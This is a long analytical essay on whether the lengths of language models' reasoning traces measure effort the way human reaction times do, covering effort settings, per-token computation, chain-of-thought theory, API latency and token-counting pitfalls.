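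On those tasks, gpt-oss-120b apparently didn't need a trace to reach its usual accuracy, so its token counts there can't measure how much work the problems require of it. They may still measure work that it does, just as a person who can add two numbers mentally may write the sum out anyway. Alternatively, the model may have moved its working into the answer, as DeepSeek-V3 does, so an experimenter who wants to remove written reasoning has to restrict the answer too.

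It is also debatable whether a good measure has to pass this kind of test. A barometer measures air pressure even though moving its needle by hand doesn't change the pressure. But a reasoning trace is part of the process that produces the answer, so removing it removes computation, which makes the experiment a fair test of whether the model needed that computation.

The experiment is a weaker test of the original finding, which was only about which problems elicit more tokens. A model could write more on exactly the problems that slow people down, even if it didn't need the extra tokens to solve them. De Varda and colleagues can therefore accept the result and keep their correlation, but it is harder to keep describing the extra tokens as work the model must do to solve the problem.

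### A setting that barely changed the traces

Hu and Wang used the same setting to ask whether the match between token counts and human times depends on how much a model reasons. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at all three levels on every original task except ARC.

They considered three possible outcomes. The match might improve steadily with effort, because more computation could follow the differences between problems more closely. It might peak at medium effort, if the models think too little at the low setting and too much at the high one. Or it might stay the same, which they would take as a sign that training fixes how a model distributes tokens across problems.

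The match stayed the same:

| Effort setting | Average correlation within tasks | Correlation across tasks | Arithmetic contrasts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.52 | 0.893 | 16 of 16 |
| Medium | 0.51 | 0.887 | 16 of 16 |
| High | 0.51 | 0.892 | 15 of 16 |

Hu and Wang conclude that the match with human effort is "a training-time achievement" that survives changes in the setting.

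However, the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, in both numerals and words, the average trace was about as long at high effort as at low effort. Trace length changed more on logical consistency and relational reasoning, but the change was small compared with the differences between tasks. If a model writes nearly the same number of tokens at every setting, the correlation between its token counts and the same human times must also be nearly the same.

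Hu and Wang anticipated this problem, writing that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting didn't change the length of the traces. When the change turned out to be small, they treated that as a finding about the models. On their account, the setting limits the length of a trace, and training has already determined how much of that limit the model uses on each problem. This fits the arithmetic result, since a limit wouldn't affect a trace that is already short. The result also fits a simpler possibility, that gpt-oss learned to respond only weakly to the setting on easy problems.

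The weak response to the effort setting also affects how to interpret the earlier experiment by Vankov and colleagues, who used the larger of the same two models. Their low-effort and high-effort conditions on arithmetic probably produced traces of almost equal length. Only the condition without a trace changed trace length substantially.

Effort settings can have much larger effects. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* gave models a series of choices along with nudges such as a default option. GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much at medium. More reasoning also made the strongest models' choices less sensitive to the nudges. A similarly strong manipulation would have been a better test of whether effort changes the correlation with human times.

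Hu and Wang also tested the differences between settings using Bayes factors. Here, a Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the settings differ, divided by the probability of the data if they don't. The three comparisons gave values of 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43, so the data were a little over twice as probable if the setting made no difference. By convention, values between one third and three are inconclusive, as Hu and Wang acknowledge.

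Their calculation may slightly understate the evidence for no difference. The formula they cite, applied to the t values they report, gives a Bayes factor of about 0.30 for each comparison, just past the threshold for moderate evidence. But each test uses only twelve pairs of correlations (two models on six tasks), and with so few pairs the formula can't go below about 0.29, even if the averages are identical. More data would produce a stronger Bayes factor but wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the traces hardly changed.

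The correlation uses the logarithm of trace length, so doubling the length of every trace in a task would add the same constant to every value and leave the correlation unchanged. The effort setting changes the correlation only when it lengthens some traces proportionally more than others.

In the data from Arthur, the correlation for gpt-oss-20b was 0.34 at low effort, 0.41 at the default medium setting and 0.30 at high effort. The peak at medium effort is probably noise, though it resembles the one Hu and Wang considered. The difference between low and high effort was far from significant, and averaging repeated attempts at the medium setting had changed the correlation there by more than any of these gaps.

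### Allocation or habit

The arithmetic contrasts are better evidence than the unchanged correlations, because each contrast compares different problems at the same effort setting. Hu and Wang compared addition with subtraction, sums that require no carrying with sums that do, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. They tested both models on problems written in numerals and in words, which makes 16 comparisons at each setting and 48 across the three settings. In 47 of them, the models wrote more for the kind of problem that people find harder. The exception was gpt-oss-20b at high effort, which wrote negligibly more for one-digit problems than for two-digit problems when they were written in words.

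This is compatible with the finding that gpt-oss-120b wrote similar amounts for single-digit and double-digit sums, because Hu and Wang counted a comparison as a success if the harder problems had longer traces on average, however small the difference. Vankov and colleagues expected many more tokens for double-digit sums but saw about the same number, and they used only 12 problems. A small increase in tokens would count as a success under Hu and Wang's criterion and still be much smaller than the increase in human times.

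The 48 comparisons are also close to 16 results counted three times, because arithmetic traces were almost the same length at every effort setting. Agreement in all 16 would still be very unlikely by chance, but question length could explain part of it, since a problem with three numbers is longer than one with two.

Carrying is a better test because it adds a step without making the question longer. The sums 47 + 32 and 47 + 38 are the same length, but only the second requires a carry. When problems were written in numerals, people were slower if they had to carry, and gpt-oss-120b wrote significantly more at all three effort settings. When problems were written in words, the effect was not significant in people or in the two models combined. Hu and Wang argue that a generic verbose template would not produce such a specific pattern.

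Hu and Wang are right about a template that pads every answer equally. But the pattern across formats is less secure than it looks, because a significant effect for numerals and a nonsignificant one for words don't establish that the two effects differ. That would take a direct comparison. They also say that the match improves with model size, but they tested only two sizes.

More importantly, Vankov and colleagues proposed a different kind of habit. If harder problems in the training data have longer demonstrations, then demonstrations of sums with a carry probably include an extra line for the carry. A model that had learned this pattern would write more for those sums. The contrasts show that trace length depends on the steps in a problem, but a habit learned from step-by-step solutions would produce the same result.

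An unchanged correlation doesn't help to choose between these accounts either. The model may have learned an allocation policy of writing more where more reasoning improves its chance of being right, or a habit of writing more on problems that resemble those with long solutions. Training would have fixed either one, so either could survive a change of setting. Hu and Wang argue that a coincidence between unrelated processes should not remain stable under intervention. To the extent that there was an intervention, this counts against a coincidence, but it doesn't rule out a learned habit, since training would have produced that.

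They have one argument that the match is not just a habit copied from demonstrations. Models trained only to imitate reasoning traces match human times less well than models trained by reinforcement learning, but they should do about as well if imitation were the whole source of the match. This suggests that reinforcement learning adds something, which could be a better allocation of tokens or a more consistent habit.

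The two accounts make different predictions about what the extra tokens achieve. Wang proposes an experiment that would measure this by randomly assigning token budgets to repeated attempts at the same problem. When the model finishes or reaches its budget, the experimenter asks for a final answer in the same way every time. The quantity of interest is

p(correct | do(B = b), model, item)

which is the probability of a correct answer when the experimenter sets the budget B to b tokens for a given model and problem. The "do" marks the difference from ordinary observation. If researchers only compare the long and short traces that a model happens to produce, the long ones may come from attempts that were already going badly. Random assignment removes that confusion.

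Suppose a model normally writes 200 tokens on one problem and 2,000 on another, and the experimenter limits both to 200. If the model writes more where extra tokens help, its accuracy on the second problem should fall under the limit and recover as the limit is raised. If the extra tokens don't help, its accuracy on that problem should be about the same with 200 tokens as with 2,000. The result could also be mixed, with accuracy rising up to 800 tokens and then staying flat.

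Arthur offers some evidence for allocation, because gpt-oss-20b wrote more on stories that took people longer, and raising the effort setting helped most on the stories that people most often got wrong. A budget experiment would show how many of each story's tokens contributed to that gain. It would need problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, which rules out most of the arithmetic problems that the two sides have argued about.

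## An easy and a hard question answered in one token

The studies so far compare traces of different lengths. When two requests and their answers are equally long, a standard language model does the same amount of arithmetic for both, even if one question is much harder.

The answer to both "Is 449340 a prime number?" and "Is 449341 a prime number?" is no. Anyone who knows what a prime is can reject the first number at a glance because it ends in zero. The second is 641 × 701, and someone who tried dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn would reach the first factor on the 116th attempt. Both answers are one word long, but the first would take a person a second and the second perhaps half an hour.

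Suppose an experimenter asks gpt-oss-120b both questions, stops it from writing a trace and takes the first token of each answer. The two questions have the same number of tokens. Suppose also that each request is 100 tokens long, including the usual instructions, and that the model answers "No" both times.

### Counting the operations

The usual two operations per parameter are one multiplication and one addition. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, add a term for attention, the mechanism through which the network draws on earlier tokens. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, breaks attention into two main products. Each layer compares the current token with every earlier one, then mixes in content from the earlier tokens according to the results. For each earlier token, each product takes two operations per unit of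 attention width, which is how many values the layer compares. This gives:

operations for one token ≈ 2 × active parameters + 4 × layers × attention width × earlier tokens

On average, a token has only half of the text before it, so the 4 becomes the 2 in Kaplan and colleagues' formula.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has 116.83 billion parameters but uses only 5.13 billion for any one token. Each of its 36 layers contains 128 alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects four for each token. The two prime questions may activate different experts, but the number of active experts and their size stay the same. The parameters therefore account for about 10.26 billion operations per token whatever the question.

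The attention width is 4,096 (64 attention heads with 64 values each). Half the layers look back over the whole text and the other half over only 128 tokens, so attention becomes expensive only in long texts:

| Earlier tokens | Operations for parameters | Operations for attention | Total for one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.26 billion | 0.06 billion | 10.3 billion |
| 1,000 | 10.26 billion | 0.33 billion | 10.6 billion |
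| 10,000 | 10.26 billion | 2.99 billion | 13.2 billion |
| 100,000 | 10.26 billion | 29.5 billion | 39.8 billion |

The pass that produces "No" takes about 10.3 billion operations for either number, and reading the whole request takes about a trillion. The network multiplies different values for the two questions but performs the same number of multiplications.

The computation spent on a token thus depends on how much text came before it and doesn't indicate how hard the question is. If the easy question came at the end of a 100,000-token document, its answer token would take nearly four times as many operations as the answer to the hard question asked on its own.

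Total computation adds little to a token count. After a 100-token request, a trace of 1,000 tokens brings the total to about 11.5 trillion operations, and a trace of 10,000 tokens brings it to about 119 trillion. Ten times as many tokens take 10.3 times as much computation. A researcher who found that both quantities correlate with human reaction times would not have two pieces of evidence. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between tokens and computation is not convergent validity, because one is almost a restatement of the other. (Batching and speculative decoding, two techniques for serving many users quickly, complicate the relation between tokens and hardware time.)

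### Thinking without writing

People can vary how much they think without saying or writing anything. In the arithmetic data that Hu and Wang used, people took longer on the harder kind of problem in all eight comparisons, significantly so in six, even though they didn't have to write out their working.

A model that has to answer in one token can't take longer on a hard question. If the forward pass doesn't find that 641 divides 449341, the software still picks a token. "No" would be a good guess, since about four in five numbers of this size that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are not prime. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the network found a factor, and the operation count doesn't show whether it calculated or guessed.

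A model of this kind can use more computation on the harder question only by generating more tokens, which is the main argument for counting them.

### What each token adds

Generating tokens also allows a longer chain of dependent steps, which the number of operations doesn't measure. Reading a 1,000-token prompt and writing a 1,000-token trace take roughly the same number of operations, but the network can process the whole prompt in parallel. Within that pass, each layer uses only results from the layer below, so no chain of dependent steps in gpt-oss-120b can be longer than its 36 layers. When the model writes a token and feeds it back in, another pass through the 36 layers can build on the earlier result. A 1,000-token trace therefore allows a chain up to a thousand times as long.

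Only some problems need such chains. People are slow to answer the prime question because they try one divisor at a time, but none of the 116 divisions depends on another, so a wide enough network could do them in parallel. Tracking five labeled cups through a long series of swaps is different, because the effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left the cups.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much intermediate tokens add for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Their results depend on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

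- With no intermediate tokens, a transformer can't simulate every finite-state machine. Such a machine has a fixed set of states and moves from one to another with each symbol it reads, as the cups do with each swap.
- If the number grows only with the logarithm of n, the transformer gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine.
- If it can grow as any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

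The claim about transformers with no intermediate tokens depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that TC⁰ (roughly, what circuits of constant depth can compute) is smaller than NC¹ (what circuits of logarithmic depth can compute). The claims about what longer traces make possible are only that suitable parameters exist for a slightly idealized network, and training may not find them.

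*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit in small transformers. The task amounts to tracking the orientation of a solid through a series of rotations, with 60 possible orientations. Without writing out intermediate steps, a two-layer network could follow about the first 8 rotations, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. Networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved sequences of up to 128 rotations without error. When the researchers replaced this text with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 60.

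Networks trained to write down the orientation only at regular intervals also did no better than chance. The cause is probably a failure of training rather than a limit of depth, since a four-layer network can combine many rotations in one pass. Training can therefore leave a model needing more tokens than the problem requires.

The same caution applies to larger models. He and colleagues described the rotation task in words to Qwen3 models. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of four-rotation problems with its full trace, but no Qwen3 model solved more than 3% without a trace. However, a two-layer network can learn to follow four rotations in one pass, and the Qwen3 models did equally badly on versions of the task that don't require serial steps. The Qwen3 models had evidently not learned to do the task without writing.

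When He and colleagues replaced the traces of four reasoning models with filler, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition math problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on a harder set, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). By contrast, gpt-oss-120b lost almost nothing on most of the easier tasks when Vankov and colleagues removed its trace. The tokens in a trace can contribute computation that the model needs, but their number sets only an upper limit on the length of the chain of dependent steps, and a model may use much less of that length or none of it.

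### Steps and states

If tokens serve mainly as serial steps, trace length should correlate with some kinds of difficulty better than others. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, tested this on ten tasks that they could model as finite-state machines. In one, a pointer moves around a circular array according to instructions such as "pointer = pointer + 9", and the model reports where it ends up. More instructions mean more steps, and a longer array means more possible states. The researchers varied the number of steps and the number of states separately.

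They grouped each model's answers by length for each combination of steps and states, then found the length at which accuracy peaked, which they call the critical length.

The critical length correlated with the number of steps, at about 0.8 on average across eleven models and at least 0.60 for every model. Its correlation with the number of states averaged only 0.23, but ranged from -0.88 for a small model trained on R1's output to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B. Without the small model, the average would be 0.34. The number of states seems to matter much less than the number of steps, but it may still matter in some cases.

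Two features of the design may exaggerate the contrast. Adding instructions makes the question longer, whereas enlarging the array changes only a few numbers in the text, so the result for steps partly reflects question length. The two correlations also depend on how widely the researchers varied steps and states, which have no common scale.

Still, Lee and colleagues could predict the critical length on new versions of a task from the numbers of steps and states alone, and their predictions accounted for 65% of its variation on average. When they kept only answers close to the predicted length, accuracy rose for 14 of the 15 models, by up to 3.8 percentage points.

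The distinction may explain why gpt-oss-120b wrote about as many tokens for single-digit sums as for double-digit ones in the experiment by Vankov and colleagues. Larger numbers increase the number of possible values more than the number of steps, at least for a network that adds two-digit numbers in one step. OpenAI's tokenizer also represents any whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so two-digit numbers take no more tokens to write than single-digit ones. People, however, take longer when the numbers have more digits. Human response times and token counts should therefore agree better when problems differ in their number of steps than when they differ in how much each step has to handle.

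### Designs that vary the work per token

The standard design uses a fixed amount of computation per token, but other designs vary it. In a network with early exit, software checks partway through whether the prediction is already unlikely to change and, if so, skips the remaining layers. If a 36-layer network stops after layer 12, the token takes about a third of the usual computation but still counts as one token.

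Adaptive computation time, which the computer scientist Alex Graves proposed in 2016, lets a network process one input repeatedly before it moves to the next, and a small trained unit determines when to stop. The training objective includes a penalty for each repetition, so training favors repetition only where it reduces errors enough to outweigh the penalty. This is closer to the psychologists' idea of effort than a token count is, because the amount of processing can vary and each repetition is penalized, although the penalty applies only during training.

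Looped or recurrent-depth models run the same block of layers several times for each token. Thirty-two loops take eight times as much computation in that block as four loops, with no change in the token count. Other models reason in hidden vectors, feeding the network's internal state back in as the next input without first turning it into a token. Each of these steps is a full forward pass that extends the serial chain but leaves no text to count. The limits on serial work apply here too, as He and colleagues show, since a fixed number of hidden steps can't solve a problem whose required chain keeps growing.

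Token counts can also overstate serial work. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once over a set number of passes, so a text of 1,000 tokens might take only 50 passes. Filler tokens, whose content is fixed in advance, let the network do more computation in parallel without adding serial steps. For all these designs, the number of successive passes and the number of layers in each would measure serial work better than the length of the text.

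According to their published designs, DeepSeek-R1 and the gpt-oss models use nearly the same amount of compute for each token, apart from attention. Davidson compared o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with people, but OpenAI, xAI and Google have not published the full designs of these models, so equal compute per token is only an assumption for them.

### Predictions that settle late

Even in a standard network, a fixed number of operations may accomplish more for one token than for another. "No" might already be the leading candidate at layer 15 for the number ending in zero, but only at layer 33 for 641 × 701. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, built a measure of reasoning effort on this idea. (This is a different Chen from the one who studied invented words.)

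Normally, software converts only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The researchers applied the same conversion after every layer to get a provisional prediction from each. They measured how much each provisional prediction differed from the final one, on a scale from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common. A token settles at the first layer where this difference is 0.5 or less. A token that settles in roughly the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in gpt-oss-120b) counts as a deep-thinking token. The deep-thinking ratio is the proportion of such tokens in a response.

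In one example from gpt-oss-120b, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while whatever followed a plus or equals sign settled late. The answer, 13, settled late the first time it appeared and earlier when the model repeated it. This pattern makes sense for a measure of where the model's effort goes, and a plain token count would not show it.

Under this definition, a token counts as settled once one layer's prediction comes close to the final one, even if later layers' predictions move away again. The ratio doesn't measure the amount of computation, because the layers above the settling point still run. A token that settles at layer 5 takes as many operations as one that settles at layer 35.

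Chen, Peng and colleagues tested the deep-thinking ratio on four sets of hard math and science questions. They used eight model variants: the two gpt-oss models at three effort settings each, a Qwen3 model and a Llama model trained on R1's output. For each of the 32 combinations of variant and question set, they sorted the responses into five groups by ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. They did the same for token count and several measures of the model's confidence. The average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for the deep-thinking ratio and -0.594 for token count. Token count correlated positively with accuracy in only three of the 32 combinations, all of them with gpt-oss-120b at low effort.

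The researchers conclude that raw length is an unreliable measure of effective reasoning, but its consistently negative correlation is still informative. A rule that favored shorter responses would have an average correlation of 0.594, not far below that of the new deep-thinking ratio, and would beat the ratio in 12 of the 32 combinations. Each correlation is based on only five groups, so many of these differences could be noise. The researchers fairly object that reversing the sign is an unprincipled adjustment made after the fact, but the comparison still shows that the deep-thinking ratio is only a modestly better predictor.

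A larger problem is that accuracy doesn't measure effort. People work harder on hard problems and also get more of them wrong, so a good measure of effort could easily correlate negatively with accuracy. The five groups appear to mix responses to different questions. If so, longer responses may be less accurate partly because harder questions produce them. The result is evidence against using length to predict success, but it provides little evidence about whether length measures effort.

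The researchers also used the deep-thinking ratio to choose among responses. They generated 48 responses per question, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. With gpt-oss-120b, this matched or beat a vote over all 48 on every question set with about half the compute. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each response, and on the 2025 AIME this did as well as using the whole response (94.7% against 94.0%). Fifty tokens seem unlikely to reveal how much work a solution of several thousand would involve, so the ratio may instead reflect how an attempt begins, such as whether the model starts with a promising approach.

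Hu and Wang call token count "a coarse proxy" and suggest that a measure like this one may capture effort better, but they kept token counts to compare their results with earlier work. Neither team compared the deep-thinking ratio with human reaction times. Questions like the two about primes would suit that comparison. If every request had the same length and every answer were a single token, length and computation would be constant, so any correlation with people's times would have to come from how late the predictions settle.

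## Timing a model through a commercial service

De Varda and colleagues counted tokens instead of seconds because running time varies with hardware. When researchers use a model through a commercial service, the times they measure also include delays caused by other customers, because they send each question over the internet to a company that runs the model on shared machines.

### Where the seconds go

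Suppose an experimenter sends the question "Is 449341 a prime number?" to a hosted reasoning model, which writes an 800-token trace and then answers "No". The latency has four parts:

latency ≈ network delay + queueing + reading the prompt + (tokens generated × seconds per token)

*LLM API Latency Explained*, a guide for programmers, groups the first three parts as the time to first token. In its example, they take 0.8 seconds and the model then generates 500 tokens at 25 milliseconds each, for a total of 13.3 seconds. Generation takes an even larger share of the time when a model writes a long trace. If the service hides the trace, the first token the experimenter sees arrives only after the model has finished reasoning.

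The network delay depends on the distance to the data center and the traffic along the route. A company with several data centers may send two identical requests to different ones, which may have different queues and even different chips. Time in the queue depends on how many other people are using the service, so a request that would be processed immediately on Sunday night may have to wait on Monday afternoon.

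A model takes longer to read a longer prompt, unless the service has recently processed the same text. Many services store their processing of the start of a prompt and reuse it when a later request starts the same way, which is called prompt caching. An experimenter who puts the same long instructions before every question may therefore wait longer for the first answer than for the rest, which in a person would look like an effect of practice.

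Caching can also distort a comparison between effort settings. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives an example of three requests about the same 3,546-token passage. The service processed the passage for the first request and reused the stored results for the second. Before the third, the user lowered the effort setting from high to medium, and the service had to process the passage again, which added processing time even if the lower setting shortened the reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Thinking* both describe ways to change the setting partway through a conversation on some newer models without losing the stored results.

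### Other people's requests

The last part of the latency, seconds per token, depends on the size of the model, the speed of the chip, and batching, which means processing many users' requests together.

Companies use batches because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory before it can compute with them, and the fetching is usually slower than the computation. Suppose a model uses 5 billion parameters for each token, at one byte per parameter, and runs on a chip that can read 3 trillion bytes per second and perform a quadrillion operations per second. Fetching the parameters takes about 1.7 milliseconds, while the 10 billion operations take about 0.01 milliseconds. A chip that served one user at a time would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. With a batch, it can fetch the parameters once and use them for every user in the batch.

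As the batch grows, each user's tokens arrive more slowly, particularly if other users have sent long documents. In gpt-oss-120b, the router also sends different users' tokens to different experts, so the chip has more parameters to fetch. Each of the experimenter's tokens still takes the same number of operations but more time.

### Drafting predictable text

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass, just as it can read a whole prompt in parallel. The software keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails the check, and the large model supplies the next token. With a suitable rule for accepting tokens, the text has the same probability distribution as text the large model writes alone.

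How much time this saves depends on how often the small model's guesses pass. If it drafts k tokens at a time and each has the same independent probability a of passing, then on average

tokens gained per pass of the large model = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With drafts of four tokens, the large model produces about 4.1 tokens per pass if it accepts 90% of the guesses, and about 1.9 if it accepts half. An 800-token trace would then take about 195 passes in the first case and 413 in the second. If we ignore drafting time, the less predictable trace takes about twice as long to arrive, although both have the same number of tokens.

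When a small model drafts text for a larger one to check, latency could be more informative than a token count in one respect, because reasoning about a hard problem may be less predictable than reasoning about an easy one. But unusual notation or a language that the small model handles badly would also slow the text down. The time saved reflects how well the small model predicts the larger one, and an outside experimenter usually can't find out whether a service used drafting for a particular answer.

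OpenAI also lets customers provide the draft themselves, through a feature called predicted outputs. According to OpenAI's *Latency optimization*, this can greatly reduce latency when the customer already knows most of the text, such as when editing code.

### Fifteen seconds against a tenth of a second

Some services charge more for faster processing. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers speeds up to 2.5 times faster on GPT-5.6 Sol, with a target of more than 80 tokens per second. Suppose Fast mode delivers exactly 80 tokens per second and standard processing delivers 32. The same model could then generate the same 800-token trace for the same question in 10 seconds in Fast mode or 25 seconds in standard processing.

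In Sternberg's memory experiment, three extra digits slowed people's answers by about a tenth of a second. The difference in the time taken to generate the trace at the two serving speeds is about 150 times as large. Even a 1% drop in speed, from 80 tokens per second to 79.2, would add a tenth of a second to that time.

Comparing proportions is fairer, because effects on models can be much larger than effects on people. In Davidson's experiment, the smallest increase in trace length for posts with matching slurs was 51%. That would lengthen an 800-token trace to 1,208 tokens, which take about 15 seconds at the faster speed. This is still 10 seconds less than 800 tokens take at the slower speed, so an experimenter who didn't know the speeds differed would conclude that the harder choice had required less work.

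An experimenter can use different speeds for the two conditions by accident. OpenAI warns that if a customer's Fast mode traffic rises too quickly, it may send the excess to standard processing. A researcher who submits hundreds of questions at once could end up with some answers from each mode.

Sending the questions in random order prevents slow periods from affecting one condition more than the other, but it doesn't remove the noise. If latency varies with a standard deviation of 3 seconds when the trace length is fixed, reliably detecting a difference of a tenth of a second would take about 14,000 requests per condition. Detecting the 5-second difference from a 51% longer trace would take fewer than ten. Latency is therefore impractical for measuring effects as small as most of those in reaction-time research, but it can be used to detect large changes in how much a model writes.

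Display settings can also affect the measured time. Anthropic lets users omit the summary of the reasoning trace, which makes the visible answer start to arrive sooner, although users pay for the same number of reasoning tokens either way.

### What companies disclose about the trace

Token counts avoid most of these problems, since a slow network or a crowded server doesn't directly change how many tokens a trace has. With the leading commercial models, however, researchers have to take the count from the company. Current documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describes similar arrangements:

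| Company | What users can read | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary, if they ask for one | Reasoning tokens |
| Anthropic | A summary, which newer models omit by default | Tokens in the full trace |
| Google | A summary, if they ask for one | Tokens in the full trace |

OpenAI's documentation covers GPT-6.2, Anthropic's covers Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Researchers using open models such as gpt-oss and R1 can read the trace and count the tokens themselves.

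A researcher who can't read the trace can't tell whether 800 tokens contain a calculation, a repeated check or a plan for formatting the answer. The summary is no substitute, because it doesn't necessarily get longer when the trace does. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study by Nous Research, a company that develops open models, compared the number of characters that services returned with the number of tokens they billed. Open models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for complete text. Gemini models returned about one; their visible text was compressed but still grew with the trace. OpenAI's models and most Claude models returned 0.3, and their visible text didn't grow with the trace.

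Nous Research also found some of the reported reasoning counts unreliable. Claude's count covered only the visible version of the trace, and some other services reported more reasoning tokens than total tokens. Anthropic says its service now reports a separate count for the raw reasoning.

A reported total may also include tokens that are neither reasoning nor answer. OpenAI states that some models generate hidden tokens to mark the parts of a message, and that it doesn't always itemize them. A programmer reported on OpenAI's community forum that he or she had asked for "Hello, world!" and been billed for 214 output tokens. The visible answer had 4 tokens and the reasoning had 192, which leaves 18 unexplained. Eighteen extra tokens hardly matter in a trace of several thousand, but they could obscure the difference in reasoning length between two easy sums. Researchers should use the reasoning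 count instead of the total where a service reports both.

Very short and very long traces also cause problems. At low or medium effort, a Claude model may skip the trace on a simple question. The token count is then zero, which has no logarithm, so an analysis like De Varda's would have to drop the question or treat it separately. A long trace can be cut off at the user's output limit, so that the recorded length is shorter than the trace would have been. Nous Research chose easier math problems partly to avoid this, but leaving out the hardest problems narrows the range of difficulty.

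### The same reasoning in more tokens

A tokenizer is software that splits text into tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, the same text can have different token counts depending on the model, its encoding and the language.

Two models could write identical calculations and have very different token counts because their tokenizers split numbers differently. OpenAI's recent tokenizers split numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 449341 takes two tokens, while a tokenizer that gives each digit its own token uses six. Within one model, longer numbers can also lengthen the trace without adding any steps.

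The language of a problem also affects the token count. A tokenizer built mainly from English text tends to split words in other languages into more pieces, so a translated trace may have more tokens for the same argument. This would confound a study that gave English problems to one group and Hungarian problems to another, then compared the model's counts with each group's reaction times. With an open model, researchers could count characters or reasoning steps as a check, but they can't if the trace is hidden.

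Differences in style often affect token counts more than differences between tokenizers. Nous Research gave models a competition problem about apples on six trees. An updated version of R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. The gpt-oss trace used clipped phrases, little formatting, and much less text to check the result. When asked which continent Brazil is on, R1 wrote a paragraph that included speculation about whether the question was for a school assignment, while the gpt-oss trace only restated the question and answered it.

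Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps between commercial models in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*. On one probability problem, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, though both got the right answer and their visible solutions were similar. Over nine sets of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash used 208 million reasoning tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 used 24 million. These totals don't show that Gemini worked nearly nine times as hard, because the models differ in size and style, and the companies may not count tokens in quite the same way.

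Even within one model, token counts may not reflect how hard people find a problem if the model is familiar with it. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that hides no prize, and the contestant may switch. Most people wrongly think that switching makes no difference. The trace from gpt-oss-120b was only a few short sentences, because the model recognized the puzzle and already had the answer. Its trace for a reversed version was much longer. The models that Nous Research tested generally used fewer tokens on the standard versions of famous puzzles than on altered ones, though altering two math problems made almost no difference. Famous puzzles are therefore a poor choice for comparing token counts with human reaction times.

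### Several agents at once

A service can also divide a task among several copies of a model. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026), the Ultra setting of GPT-5.6 uses roughly the same effort level as the Max setting but speeds up the work with four subagents.

Suppose four subagents each write 2,000 tokens at the same time, and a main agent then writes 500 to combine their results. The total is 8,500 tokens, but the longest sequence written one after another is 2,500. If each agent writes 50 tokens per second, the work takes 50 seconds, whereas a single agent writing all 8,500 tokens would take 170.

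A person's reaction time measures both the labor spent on a problem and the wait for an answer, because only one person is working. If four people work on a problem for an hour, they spend four hours of labor, but the answer arrives after one. When a model uses several agents, total tokens correspond to the labor and elapsed time to the wait, so neither is the obvious counterpart to a reaction time. For questions about serial reasoning, the longest sequence is the better measure, but it can't be determined from the total. OpenAI's pro mode, for example, bills for the sum of all the work the model does to produce an answer. Researchers who want to compare a model with individual people should choose a setting that uses one agent.

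### The same question six times

Even with one model, one language and one agent, the token count changes from attempt to attempt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues sent each of 60 competition math questions to three models six times. In March 2026 they reported that, in the most extreme case, GPT-5 Mini's longest trace for a question had 9.7 times as many tokens as its shortest for the same question.

That was the largest ratio among 180 combinations of question and model. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.38 for GPT-5 Mini, 0.24 for GPT-5.2 and 0.13 for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers made the five repeat attempts on different days from the first, so changes to the service may account for some of the variation. Most of it probably comes from the random choice of tokens, since one early choice can lead to a short solution or a long one.

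The effect on a correlation depends on how much the questions themselves differ. The reliability of a trace length averaged over k attempts is

reliability = variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance within questions / k)

Suppose people's times on the same questions have a reliability of 0.8, and a model varies as much between attempts as GPT-5 Mini did. In a varied set of questions, the typical trace for a question one standard deviation above the average might be 2.7 times as long as for the average question. In a set of similar questions, it might be only 1.35 times as long. Combining the formula with the reliability ceiling gives the highest correlation that an experimenter could expect (all calculated on logarithms of trace length):

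| Attempts per question | Ceiling for varied questions | Ceiling for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

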